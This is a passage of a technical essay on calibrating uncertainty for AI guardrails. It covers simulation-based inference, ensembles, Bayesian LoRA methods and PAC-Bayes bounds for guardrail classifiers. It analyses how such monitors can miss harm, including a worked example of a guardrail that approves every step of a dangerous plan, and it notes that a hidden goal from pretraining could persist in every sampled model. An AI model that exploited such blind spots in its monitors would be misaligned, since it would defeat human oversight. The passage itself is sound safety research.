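Simulation-based calibration is a related check of the whole distribution. For each new simulation, one draws many parameter values from the network's posterior and records what fraction fall below the true value. Over many simulations, these fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster near 0 and 1 if the posteriors are too narrow, and near 0.5 if the posteriors are too wide.

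A network can have perfect coverage without being useful, for example if it ignores the data and always outputs the prior. Researchers therefore also measure how much probability the network puts on the true parameters.

### Overconfident networks and ensembles

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of coverage, in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*. They used seven simulators, ranging from an artificial problem to models of colliding black holes and of star streams disturbed by dark matter. They trained five networks at each training-set size, from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, then estimated coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations.

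Every method Hermans and colleagues tested was overconfident on at least one problem. Small training sets made this worse, but large ones didn't always prevent it. The researchers consider overconfidence the more serious error in science, because a region that is too narrow can rule out a correct value, while one that is too wide only fails to rule out wrong values. Overconfidence is also the more serious error for a guardrail that has to consider every plausible harm.

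They also averaged the posteriors of the five networks. This ensemble's coverage was consistently higher than the average coverage of its members. In a test on one problem, coverage rose with the number of members. Some ensembles were still overconfident. Training each member on a different random resample of the simulations didn't always help, possibly because each member then saw fewer distinct examples.

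Averaging probably helps because it widens the regions. Suppose the correct posterior has a standard deviation of 1, and two networks each output a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.65. If one is centered 0.76 above the correct mean and the other 0.76 below it, the average of the two densities has a standard deviation of 1. If both are centered 0.76 away on the same side, the average still has a standard deviation of 0.65 and its center is still off by 0.76.

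### Averaging over weights with few simulations

Delaunoy and colleagues used their prior over the network's outputs to approximate a posterior over the weights, then averaged the outputs of 100 networks sampled from it. They compared this average with single networks, ensembles of five, and networks trained under a penalty that favors caution.

With very few simulations, a single network often excluded most of the plausible parameter values, while the Bayesian average gave wide regions. Delaunoy's thesis, *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, reports that the coverage of the Bayesian average was at worst slightly too low, which was clearly better than the other methods.

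This caution comes partly from starting at the simulator's prior, since ten simulations don't move the average far from it. A guardrail can safely fall back on the prior only if the prior assigns enough probability to harm.

The results also complicate the use of disagreement as a warning, because disagreement among the sampled networks can be low both when they have learned almost nothing and when they have learned the answer. On the benchmarks, it started low because nearly all the networks were slight variations on the prior. It rose as they began to learn from the data, then fell as the training set grew.

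Delaunoy and colleagues ran their practical test in cosmology, inferring the density of matter in the universe and how strongly it clumps. Producing 44,100 simulations had taken more than 35 million processor hours, or about 800 hours each. The team used 2,000 of these, 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. With little training data, a single network could be overconfident, while the Bayesian average stayed conservative and put more probability on the true values. A few hundred simulations were enough for calibrated, informative posteriors. However, to get useful predictions, the team had to reduce the influence of the prior over weights to a hundredth of normal, a version of the cooling used in cold posteriors.

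With 200 test cases, an estimate of 95 percent coverage has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. This sample is large enough to detect coverage of 80 percent, but far too small to check regions that should fail once in 10,000 cases, which is closer to what a guardrail against rare disasters would need.

### Agreement on simulations, disagreement on real data

All these tests used data from the simulator that generated the networks' training data. In *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues (2023) also gave their networks real data. They compared four models of how people make quick decisions, which all assume that evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. Given an experiment's results, each network outputs the posterior probability of each model.

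In one study, researchers trained 20 networks with the same configuration. They then varied the prior in 81 ways and resampled the real data 100 times, which gave 162,000 sets of posterior probabilities. Every network was nearly perfect on 8,000 simulated datasets, but the networks gave highly inconsistent answers on the real data. Changing the prior or resampling the data had little effect compared with changing the network.

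Elsemüller and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to a gap between the simulations and reality. In the networks' internal summaries of the data, the real experiment fell outside the range of the simulated ones. For a given prior and dataset, all the networks had the same target, so most of these answers must have been wrong. This is the closest test so far of the worry about a single Scientist AI network, because the networks had excellent scores on simulated data but their answers on the real data depended on the training run.

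The disagreement did at least expose the problem. Alvey and colleagues turned such disagreement into a routine check by computing the KL divergence between every pair of networks' posteriors for a given observation. In one test, they trained five networks on 10,000 simulated datasets, each with ten noisy measurements of a constant. On data similar to the training data, the largest divergence was about 0.07, equivalent to shifting the center of a Gaussian posterior by 0.37 standard deviations. When they added a bump absent from the training data to the measurements, the posteriors differed much more.

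In a separate test, the disagreement fell in proportion to the number of training simulations, then leveled off because of randomness in the training. Alvey and colleagues also warn that all the networks could converge on the same wrong answer, as the 100 BERT networks did on passive sentences.

Running several networks multiplies the computation for each query. In *Flowing with Confidence*, de Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues (2026) avoid this for flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into samples such as images or crystal structures. The training objective also has a unique solution here, but an ordinary trained network doesn't indicate which samples are unreliable. The researchers treat the weights as random and calculate how the resulting variance passes through the network, which gives each sample a confidence score in a single run. Discarding the samples with the lowest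 confidence improved the quality of the images and the stability of the crystals. The score measures how sensitive one network is to small changes in its weights, so it could miss an error that those changes don't affect. GFlowNets, the method proposed for generating theories, also have a unique target, but a score like this would need to be tested separately on them.

### Prior-fitted networks

In simulation-based inference, each network is usually trained for one simulator. A prior-fitted network covers a family of problems, which brings it closer to a general predictor. For each training example, a computer draws a random process from the prior, uses it to generate a small dataset, and hides one of the answers. The network takes the rest of the dataset as input and predicts the hidden answer. After training, it can estimate the posterior predictive for a new dataset in one pass.

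TabPFN, the best-known network trained to output posteriors, works on tables of data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes its prior as a mixture of causal models and Bayesian neural networks. So TabPFN averages over the weights of many simulated networks, but its own weights are a point estimate, much like those of Scientist AI's Predictor.

Direct evidence that these networks match their targets is limited. According to *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), most of it comes from the 2021 paper that introduced the method. That paper compared the networks' outputs with exact or sampled answers for Gaussian processes and small Bayesian neural networks. Good predictions on real tabular data are weaker evidence, since a network can predict well without computing the posterior for its stated prior.

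The calibration also holds only for problems that the prior represents well, so the credit review treats performance on real loans as something to test separately.

TabPFN's output also omits some uncertainty that users want, such as uncertainty about a treatment's average effect across a population. *TabMGP* (2025) estimates this by simulating further data from the network's own predictions and measuring how much the quantity of interest varies. The resulting regions had close to the stated coverage in most tests. But this procedure measures what the network's predictions imply about the world, and repeating it with one network can't show how a second training run would have differed.

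### Good averages with bad answers

Average calibration can hide serious errors. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Posterior SBC* that overestimates in one region can cancel out underestimates in another, and that a small region of bad answers may barely affect the result. They propose a version of simulation-based calibration that focuses on the observation at hand. The method draws parameters from the network's posterior for that observation, simulates new data from each draw, and computes the network's posterior given the old and new data together. The original draws should then be spread evenly within the new posteriors.

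This check is quick for an amortized network and can find local errors that the ordinary version misses. But it tests only possibilities to which the network assigns appreciable probability. Suppose that, in the reservoir example, a network gives theory B zero probability but outputs the correct posterior under theory A. Every draw and every simulated dataset would come from A, so the network would pass. The ordinary check draws from the original prior, so it would expose the error if B had a prior probability of one half. If B's prior probability were one in a million, even 100,000 simulations would probably never include it.

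Conformal prediction sets the size of the regions using the errors on a held-out set of cases. This gives a formal guarantee of coverage, but again only on average over cases like those in the held-out set. Delaunoy's thesis cites a proof that, when observations vary continuously, no method can guarantee coverage for each observation separately without assumptions about how the data arise.

A guardrail's estimates could be right on average but dangerously wrong for particular actions. Suppose it estimates a 1 percent chance of harm for each of 10,000 actions. The target posterior is 0.55 percent for 9,950 of them and 90 percent for the other 50. The average target is 1 percent, so the guardrail is perfectly calibrated at that estimate. But if those 50 actions are the steps of one dangerous plan, a guardrail that rejects only actions with an estimated risk above 5 percent would approve them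 all. An ensemble would help only if some members gave higher estimates for those steps, and none of these experiments tested errors concentrated in the steps of a single plan.

The checks also require a known right answer. A simulator provides one even for things nobody can observe directly, such as the mass of dark matter particles, because the value is set in the program. This isn't possible for a real question about a person's intentions. Researchers could test a Predictor on simulated people whose intentions are part of the code, but good results might not carry over to real people, since the 20 decision-making networks were also nearly perfect on simulated people but disagreed about real ones.

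## Averaging over part of the weights in large pretrained models

The networks in these tests were small enough for researchers to train the same one many times. A Predictor that handles any statement in ordinary language would have to be far larger. At that size, developers rarely train even two copies, so in most work on large models, researchers vary only a small part of the weights.

### What five members would cost

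As a rule of thumb, training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each word piece of text, and running the trained network takes about two. Training a hypothetical network with 500 billion weights on 15 trillion word pieces would take $4.5\times10^{25}$ operations, or about 65 days on 20,000 processors that each manage $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second. At $2 per processor-hour, this would cost about $62 million. Training an ensemble of five such networks would cost about $310 million and take most of a year on the same machines.

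Running five networks also takes five times as much computation as running one. A query of 2,000 word pieces takes $10^{16}$ operations instead of $2\times10^{15}$. At a billion queries a day, each member would use as much computation in about three weeks as it took to train. The weights alone would fill about 5 terabytes of memory instead of 1. Running the other four members only when the first is unsure would save most of the extra computation, but it would miss the queries on which the first is confidently wrong.

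A developer with five times the budget would usually rather train one better model. On ordinary text, most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested did worse than a single larger model.

### Cheaper ways to get several answers

Most of the cheap methods build on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a large model. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, together called an adapter:

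$$W=W_0+BA$$

If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, then $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. Training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

*LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) describes the simplest method, which is to train several adapters on one base model from different random seeds and average their output probabilities. For Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, five adapters would add about 30 million weights, less than half a percent. Each query still needs five passes through the whole network, because the adapters change the calculation in many layers.

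Dropout needs only one adapter. It randomly switches off some of the adapter's inputs, say a tenth, at each training step, and keeps doing so when the model is in use. Ten passes with different random choices give ten samples.

Variational methods learn how far each adapter weight can vary. BLoB (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) makes only $A$ random. Each entry of $A$ has a mean and a standard deviation, which training adjusts together with $B$. $B$ stays fixed across samples because randomness in both matrices made early training too noisy. Each query uses about ten random draws of $A$. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a small random matrix for each of $A$ and $B$ and expands it to full size.

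Last-layer methods vary only the weights that turn the network's final features into an answer. The rest of the network runs once, and sampling the last layer many times adds little computation. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) puts a random last layer on a language model fine-tuned with adapters. Some last-layer methods have a formula for the average, so they need no sampling. But *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, reports that dropout in the last layer alone recovers only part of the benefit of full dropout or an ensemble.

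An epistemic network adds a small second network, whose output depends on a random input $z$:

$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma\big(\phi(x),z\big)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the base network's output, $\phi(x)$ its final features, and $\sigma$ the small network. Training $\sigma$ does not change the base network (*LoRA-Ensemble*, 2024). Each draw of $z$ gives another answer and requires rerunning only the small network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) tested the idea on BERT.

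In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) added 100 small heads to a 9-billion-weight model that predicts which of two responses people prefer. The heads increased the number of weights by less than 5 percent. They asked for feedback on the pairs of responses where the heads disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, they matched the results of ordinary training on 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the models continuously, and a larger model simulated the human choices. They list uncertainty in deeper layers as future work.

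Lin and colleagues measured time on a common-sense reasoning task, relative to one ordinary adapter:

| Method | What varies | Training time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate adapters | All adapter weights | 3× | 3× |
| Dropout, 4 samples | Which adapter inputs are on | 4× | 4× |
| Last-layer Laplace | Adapter weights in the output layer | 1.05× | 1.9× |
| Full Laplace | All adapter weights | 1.12× | 4.4× |
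| BLoB, 4 samples | $A$ | 1.11× | 6.3× |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | $A$ and $B$ | 1.23× | 2.8× |

The figure for training with dropout depends on the setup. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained their dropout adapters much like ordinary ones. Most of these methods need no extra training but do need extra computation on each query, which matters more for a guardrail that checks every action.

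### The Laplace method on an adapter, step by step

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, start from an adapter that someone has already trained. Let $\theta$ be the list of all the entries of $A$ and $B$ in every layer. With a normal prior of variance $1/\lambda$ on each entry, the fitted adapter is

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\big[\ln P(D\mid\theta)+\ln P(\theta)\big]$$

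where $D$ is the fine-tuning data. The next step measures how tightly the data hold each direction in $\theta$. The curvature matrix, here the Fisher information, is

$$F=\sum_{n}\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[g_n(y)\,g_n(y)^{T}\big],\qquad g_n(y)=\nabla_\theta\ln P(y\mid x_n,\theta)\big|_{\hat\theta}$$

The sum is over the training inputs $x_n$, and the expectation is over answers $y$ drawn from the network's own output. $F$ is large in directions where a small change to the weights would alter the predictions.

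Llama 2 has about 6 million adapter weights in this setup, so $F$ would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues ignore interactions between layers. Within each layer, they approximate $F$ by combining a matrix computed from the layer's inputs with one computed from the gradients at its outputs. One of these matrices is as large as the original weight matrix, so they compress it. A simpler version that treated all the weights as independent gave no consistent improvement in calibration.

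The approximate posterior is then a normal distribution around the fitted adapter:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N(\hat\theta,\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

To make a prediction, they treat the network's scores $f$, the numbers it converts into probabilities, as linear in $\theta$ near $\hat\theta$. If $J$ holds the derivatives of the scores for a new input $x$, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $f_{\hat\theta}(x)$ and covariance $J\Sigma J^T$. The averaged prediction uses $S$ draws from it:

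$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{softmax}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x)+L\xi_s\big)_y,\qquad LL^T=J\Sigma J^T$$

Here $\xi_s$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers, and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities.

Suppose a fine-tuned guardrail gives harm a score of −4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.018. If the fine-tuning data determine the relevant weights well, the score might have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average probability is about 0.02. If the data barely constrain those weights, the standard deviation might be 3, and the average probability rises to about 0.13. With a 5 percent limit on the probability of harm, the guardrail would allow the action in the first case and block it in the second.

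Yang and colleagues found that the method added 1 to 5 percent to the memory needed for fine-tuning. But Samplawski and colleagues found that it needed far more memory than the other methods when the fine-tuned model was used, and that the gap grew with model size.

### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Fine-tuning on a small dataset often makes a language model overconfident. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90 percent confident in a group of answers and 70 percent of them are right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

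Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on WinoGrande-S, a set of common-sense puzzles. The ordinary adapter had an error of 30.8 points. Full Laplace reduced this to 7.8, BLoB to 9.4 and Bayesian-LoRA to 4.9. The gains were smaller on mathematics problems with larger models. Bayesian-LoRA lowered the error from 12.2 to 5.8 points on a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and from 9.0 to 6.3 on a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model.

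They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on questions about other subjects. The errors, in points, were:

| Method | Science (trained on) | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 9.8 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 5.4 | 39.7 | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| Full Laplace | 3.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |
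| BLoB | 3.8 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 16.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

All of these networks answered only 37 to 51 percent of the engineering, law and health questions correctly, so the best methods were still badly calibrated there. Some of Bayesian-LoRA's advantage may not come from its random weights. Lin and colleagues trained with label smoothing, which discourages confident answers. Many of their comparison figures also match those Yang and colleagues published in 2023, so the networks may differ in other ways.

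Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, chosen on held-out data, making all the answers less confident. Although it isn't Bayesian, it did about as well as several of the Bayesian methods. Samplawski and colleagues found the same on OpenBookQA with Qwen3 models of various sizes, and concluded that this kind of test can't distinguish a complicated method from a simple one.

The distinction matters for a guardrail. Suppose a network gives a dangerous action, the warm reservoir, a 0.002 chance of harm and a harmless action a 0.03 chance. Dividing the log-odds by 2 raises these to about 0.04 and 0.15. Calibration may improve on average, but the dangerous action still has the lower estimate. A useful distribution over weights would have to raise the dangerous action's estimate more than the harmless one's, and average calibration doesn't test for that.

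In another test, Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images. An 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model with an ordinary adapter still assigned high probability to its wrong answers. BLoB and Laplace gave much less confident predictions, although temperature scaling was again competitive. The Bayesian methods helped most clearly when uncertainty was used to choose which examples to label next, starting from only ten labeled examples. All of them except Laplace ended with a lower loss than the ordinary adapter.

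The advantage shrinks as the amount of data grows. Samplawski and colleagues found that all the methods performed similarly on larger versions of WinoGrande. A Scientist AI that learns from unlimited computer-generated examples would be at the large-data end of the range, except on questions that rarely come up in training.

### What the frozen base hides

All the adapters, heads and random draws share one pretrained network. If that network never learned that some disinfectants turn toxic in warm water, sampling adapters is unlikely to reveal the gap. Let $q$ be the final output and $b$ the base. The total variance over complete training runs splits into two parts:

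$$\mathrm{Var}(q)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\big[\mathrm{Var}(q\mid b)\big]}_{\text{adapters on the same base}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_b\big(\mathbb{E}[q\mid b]\big)}_{\text{differences between bases}}$$

Adapters on a single base give no information about the second part of the variance. Suppose half of all pretraining runs learn about warm water, and adapters on the bases from those runs output about 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Adapters on the other bases output about 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Differences between adapters on the same base then make up less than 1 percent of the total variance. A town with one of the worse bases could sample a thousand adapters and find that almost all of them output about 0.002.

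BLoB samples weights from a narrow distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that its covariance over the full weight matrix is singular, so the weights don't vary at all in some directions. With rank 8, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can vary in at most 32,768 of its 16.8 million dimensions. The prior is also centered on the pretrained weights, so they are the method's initial best guess.

Yang and colleagues don't average over the base model's weights because pretraining uses so much data that the resulting models are reasonably well calibrated, whereas fine-tuning data are scarce. But a model that is well calibrated on average can still make large errors on rare questions, and models from different pretraining seeds agree less on rare words than on common ones. A hidden goal acquired in pretraining could also be present in every sampled model.

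*TokUR* (2025) adds noise to the base weights themselves. The user sets the strength of the noise, so its spread doesn't measure how uncertain the weights remain given the pretraining data. The samples also stay close to one pretrained network, and Fort and colleagues found that image classifiers sampled around a single training run differed much less than classifiers from separate runs.

### Whether the varied part decides the behavior

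The objection is weaker if pretraining gives every base model much the same knowledge and fine-tuning determines how the model uses it. A base model might represent both the theory that the chemical is harmless and the theory that it is toxic, with the adapter determining which one affects the reported probability. Adapters trained from different seeds would then produce different probabilities for warm water.

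Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, offer some support for averaging over only part of the weights. They approximated networks as linear around their trained weights, then compared varying only the last layer with varying every layer. One test used film reviews and GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. They scored how well the resulting variance separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Varying the last layer scored 0.823 and varying the full network scored 0.842, a difference within the noise, and the last-layer version took about a tenth of the time. Wilson and colleagues suggest that uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves.

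But both versions vary weights around the same trained network, so the comparison can't show what a new pretraining run would change. In the image tests, ensembles of separately trained networks did best wherever the researchers could feasibly include them.

Other results suggest that earlier layers matter for calibration. On health questions, last-layer Laplace left the calibration error almost unchanged at 33.5 points, while full Laplace halved it. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that excluded one quarter of the layers at a time from the Bayesian treatment. The earliest quarter contributed most to calibration.

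McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT networks from a single base, and their results support both sides. The networks varied widely on sentences whose subject and object had been swapped, so fine-tuning alone can determine an important behavior. But they all failed on passive sentences, which may be because they shared a base or because they shared fine-tuning data.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training several adapters on each of several bases from different pretraining seeds. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) already uses this layout to trace a model's outputs to its training examples. With the ten published seeds of the 410-million-weight models that van der Wal and colleagues trained, ten adapters per seed would give 100 networks without any new pretraining. Comparing the variance between adapters on the same base with the variance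 between bases, on rare questions about harm, would show how much methods that freeze the base miss, at least at that size. If adapters on the same base disagreed nearly as much as adapters on different bases, freezing the base would lose little. The questions would need answers that researchers can compute exactly, because all 100 networks might agree on a wrong one.

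## PAC-Bayes bounds, which hold for distributions over weights

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives an upper limit on how often networks are wrong, whereas comparing networks only shows where they disagree. The limit applies to a whole distribution over weights, so it seems well suited to a predictor that averages over weights. It holds even if the prior over weights is unrealistic.

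### The theorem

Suppose someone chooses a prior $\pi$ over weight settings, then collects $n$ independent examples, and then picks another distribution $\rho$ by any method at all. It might be an approximate weight posterior, or just some noise around a trained network. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proves that for $n\ge 8$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every $\rho$ at once:

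$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(\rho),\,R(\rho)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}$$

Here $\hat R(\rho)$ is the average training error of a network whose weights come from $\rho$, and $R(\rho)$ is its average error on new examples from the same source. A wrong answer can count as 1 and a right one as 0, or one can use any other loss between 0 and 1. The function on the left measures the gap between the two error rates:

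$$\mathrm{kl}(q,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

On the right, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ measures how far $\rho$ is from the prior $\pi$. It is the average of $\ln[\rho(w)/\pi(w)]$ over weights $w$ drawn from $\rho$. The inequality can fail if the training set is unrepresentative, and $\delta$ is the largest chance of this that we accept. With $\delta=0.05$, it fails for at most one training set in 20.

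With 60,000 examples, a KL of 5,000 nats, a training error of 2 percent and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is about 9.2, so the right side is 5,009.2 divided by 60,000, or about 0.0835. The largest $p$ for which $\mathrm{kl}(0.02,p)$ is at most 0.0835 is about 0.134, so the true error is at most about 13.4 percent.

Almost all of the gap between 2 and 13.4 percent comes from the KL divergence between $\rho$ and the prior. If the two were equal, the bound would be about 2.3 percent. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the bound by only about 0.02 percentage points. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) shows how to get simpler formulas by replacing kl with a smaller function, such as $2(p-q)^2$. This makes the bound easy to solve by hand, but here it raises the bound to 22 percent.

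### Why it holds

The proof begins with a single weight setting $w$, fixed before anyone sees the data. Its training error $\hat r(w)$ is an average of $n$ independent results whose mean is the true error $r(w)$, so the two are rarely far apart. Maurer shows that, on average over training sets $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat r(w),\,r(w))}\Big]\le 2\sqrt n$$

Because $\pi$ doesn't depend on the data, the same limit holds after averaging over weights drawn from $\pi$. A nonnegative quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$,

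$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\Big[e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat r(w),\,r(w))}\Big]\le\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}$$

This statement doesn't involve $\rho$, which is why one can choose $\rho$ after seeing the data. The change-of-measure inequality then carries the result from $\pi$ to $\rho$. For any function $f$ of the weights,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[f(w)]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{f(w)}\big]$$

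The proof starts by moving the KL to the left side, which becomes the average under $\rho$ of the logarithm of $e^{f(w)}\pi(w)/\rho(w)$. Since the logarithm is concave, this is at most the logarithm of the average, and the $\rho$ in the average cancels the $\rho$ in the denominator. Setting $f(w)=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat r(w),r(w))$ and dividing by $n$ bounds the average kl over $\rho$. Because kl is convex, the kl between the average error rates is at most this average, which gives the theorem.

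For a list of 1,000 networks fixed in advance, one could instead divide $\delta$ into 1,000 parts and give each network its own guarantee. That doesn't work for infinitely many weight settings. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes change of measure as the replacement.

The theorem also gives a principled way to choose $\lambda$, the number that sets how strongly the Gibbs posterior favors low losses, for someone who cares about average error. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use an equivalent form of the bound that depends on $\rho$ only through $\lambda\hat R(\rho)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, which the Gibbs posterior minimizes. Their bound holds for every $\lambda$ at once, so one can try many values and keep the one with the lowest bound.

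### Why a single weight setting gets no finite bound

Under a continuous prior, any exact setting of the weights has probability zero. A distribution that puts all its probability on that setting therefore has an infinite KL, and the theorem says nothing about it. One can watch this happen with a single weight. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\rho$ is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$,

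$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\ln\frac1s+\frac{s^2+m^2-1}{2}$$

With $m=0$, this KL is about 1.8 nats for $s=0.1$ and 6.4 nats for $s=0.001$. Each further halving of $s$ adds about 0.69 nats, or one bit, so the KL grows without limit as $s$ shrinks. A network with a million weights, each specified to within 0.1, would have a KL of at least 1.8 million nats, which is far too large for a useful bound with 60,000 examples.

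An ordinary ensemble of five trained networks also has infinite KL, because it puts all its probability on five exact points. The theorem covers the ensemble only after someone adds noise to the weights or restricts them to a discrete set of values.

### Random networks, averages and votes

The 13.4 percent in the example applies to a predictor that draws new weights from $\rho$ for every query. This would make it an odd guardrail, since it could block an action and then allow the same action a minute later. The figure is also an average over networks, so it could mean that each network is wrong on 13.4 percent of queries, or that 13.4 percent of the networks are always wrong and the others never are.

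For a convex loss, such as the squared error of a probability, the bound also holds for the averaged prediction, because the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses (Jensen's inequality). If the random network's expected squared error is at most 0.134, the averaged output's expected squared error is also at most 0.134. The argument doesn't work for error rates, because counting wrong answers is not a convex loss.

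When a majority vote of the networks is wrong, at least half of them, weighted by $\rho$, are wrong. The vote's error rate is therefore at most twice the networks' average error rate, which makes the limit about 27 percent in the example. The vote reaches this limit only if the networks split evenly on every question that it gets wrong. If the networks make errors on different questions, the vote can be much more accurate than the average network. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) bases its analysis of voting on this average error.

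Ensembling improves these bounds very little. Suppose $\rho$ is an equal mixture of five noise distributions, each around a different trained network. The KL of the mixture is lower than the average KL of its components by at most $\ln 5$, or 1.6 nats. With a KL of about 5,000, that changes the bound by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Averaging helps because the networks disagree, but using Jensen's inequality to bound the ensemble's loss by the networks' average loss leaves out this benefit. For squared error, subtracting the variance of the networks' outputs from the bound recovers some of it, and that variance can be measured without labels.

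### From handwritten digits to language models

For years, bounds on the error of large networks exceeded 100 percent, which made them useless. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained some of the first useful ones. They trained networks on 55,000 images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They placed a normal distribution around each trained network's weights, then adjusted its center and widths to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound. They centered the prior on the network's random initial weights, which the theorem allows because those weights don't depend on the data.

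The bounds on test error were between 16 and 22 percent. Networks drawn from the distributions had test errors of about 3 percent, and the original networks had test errors below 2 percent. The smallest KL was 5,144 nats for a network with 471,000 weights, or about 0.01 nats per weight, so the distribution of a typical weight can differ only slightly from its prior.

Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels. It memorized nearly all of them but did no better than guessing on new images. Its KL was 201,131 nats, and its bound was above 100 percent. The bound could therefore be used to distinguish a network that had learned something general from one that had only memorized.

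Later work replaced the continuous prior with a discrete one. If a computer can store a network in $C$ bits, one can give it a prior probability of roughly $2^{-C}$, the same form as the prior that Bengio suggests for theories. A posterior that puts all its probability on that network then has a finite KL divergence from the prior, about $C\ln 2$ nats, so the bound applies to that single network, with no random weights.

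Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this approach for language models with up to about 800 million weights. They trained the models so that a short code could describe the change from the random starting point. Words in the same document depend on each other, so the researchers counted documents as the independent examples. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so they mixed a little of the uniform distribution into the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a mixture of 10 percent, for example, no word can have a loss above about 19 bits. The bounds guaranteed better performance than random guessing, and larger models had better bounds. A follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), counts word pieces instead of documents.

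Lamb and his co-authors apply compression to guardrails, which are language models that classify a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe. They start from trained guardrails and fine-tune small adapters on a new dataset. Only the adapter counts toward the code length, because the base model was finished before anyone drew the new examples. LoRA-GT, the most compact version, has as few as one adjustable number per layer, which scales a fixed change to the layer's weights. For a model with 32 layers, the adapter then takes 80 bits, with two bits for each number and 16 for a shared scale. An ordinary adapter took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits.

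For the guardrail model Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion weights, the results on two datasets were:

| Adapter | Test error, 1,344 examples | Bound | Test error, 300,567 examples | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 10.7% | 100% | 14.1% | 100% |
| LoRA-XS | 13.7% | 96.5% | 16.8% | 22.5% |
| LoRA-GT | 14.3% | 26.5% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

The bound for LoRA-GT on the larger dataset is tight, at less than one point above the measured error. But the most accurate network in the table has no useful bound, so a developer who wants one has to accept a guardrail that makes more mistakes. Lamb and colleagues also bound the squared error of the guardrail's probabilities, which matters more for a system that compares probabilities with a threshold.

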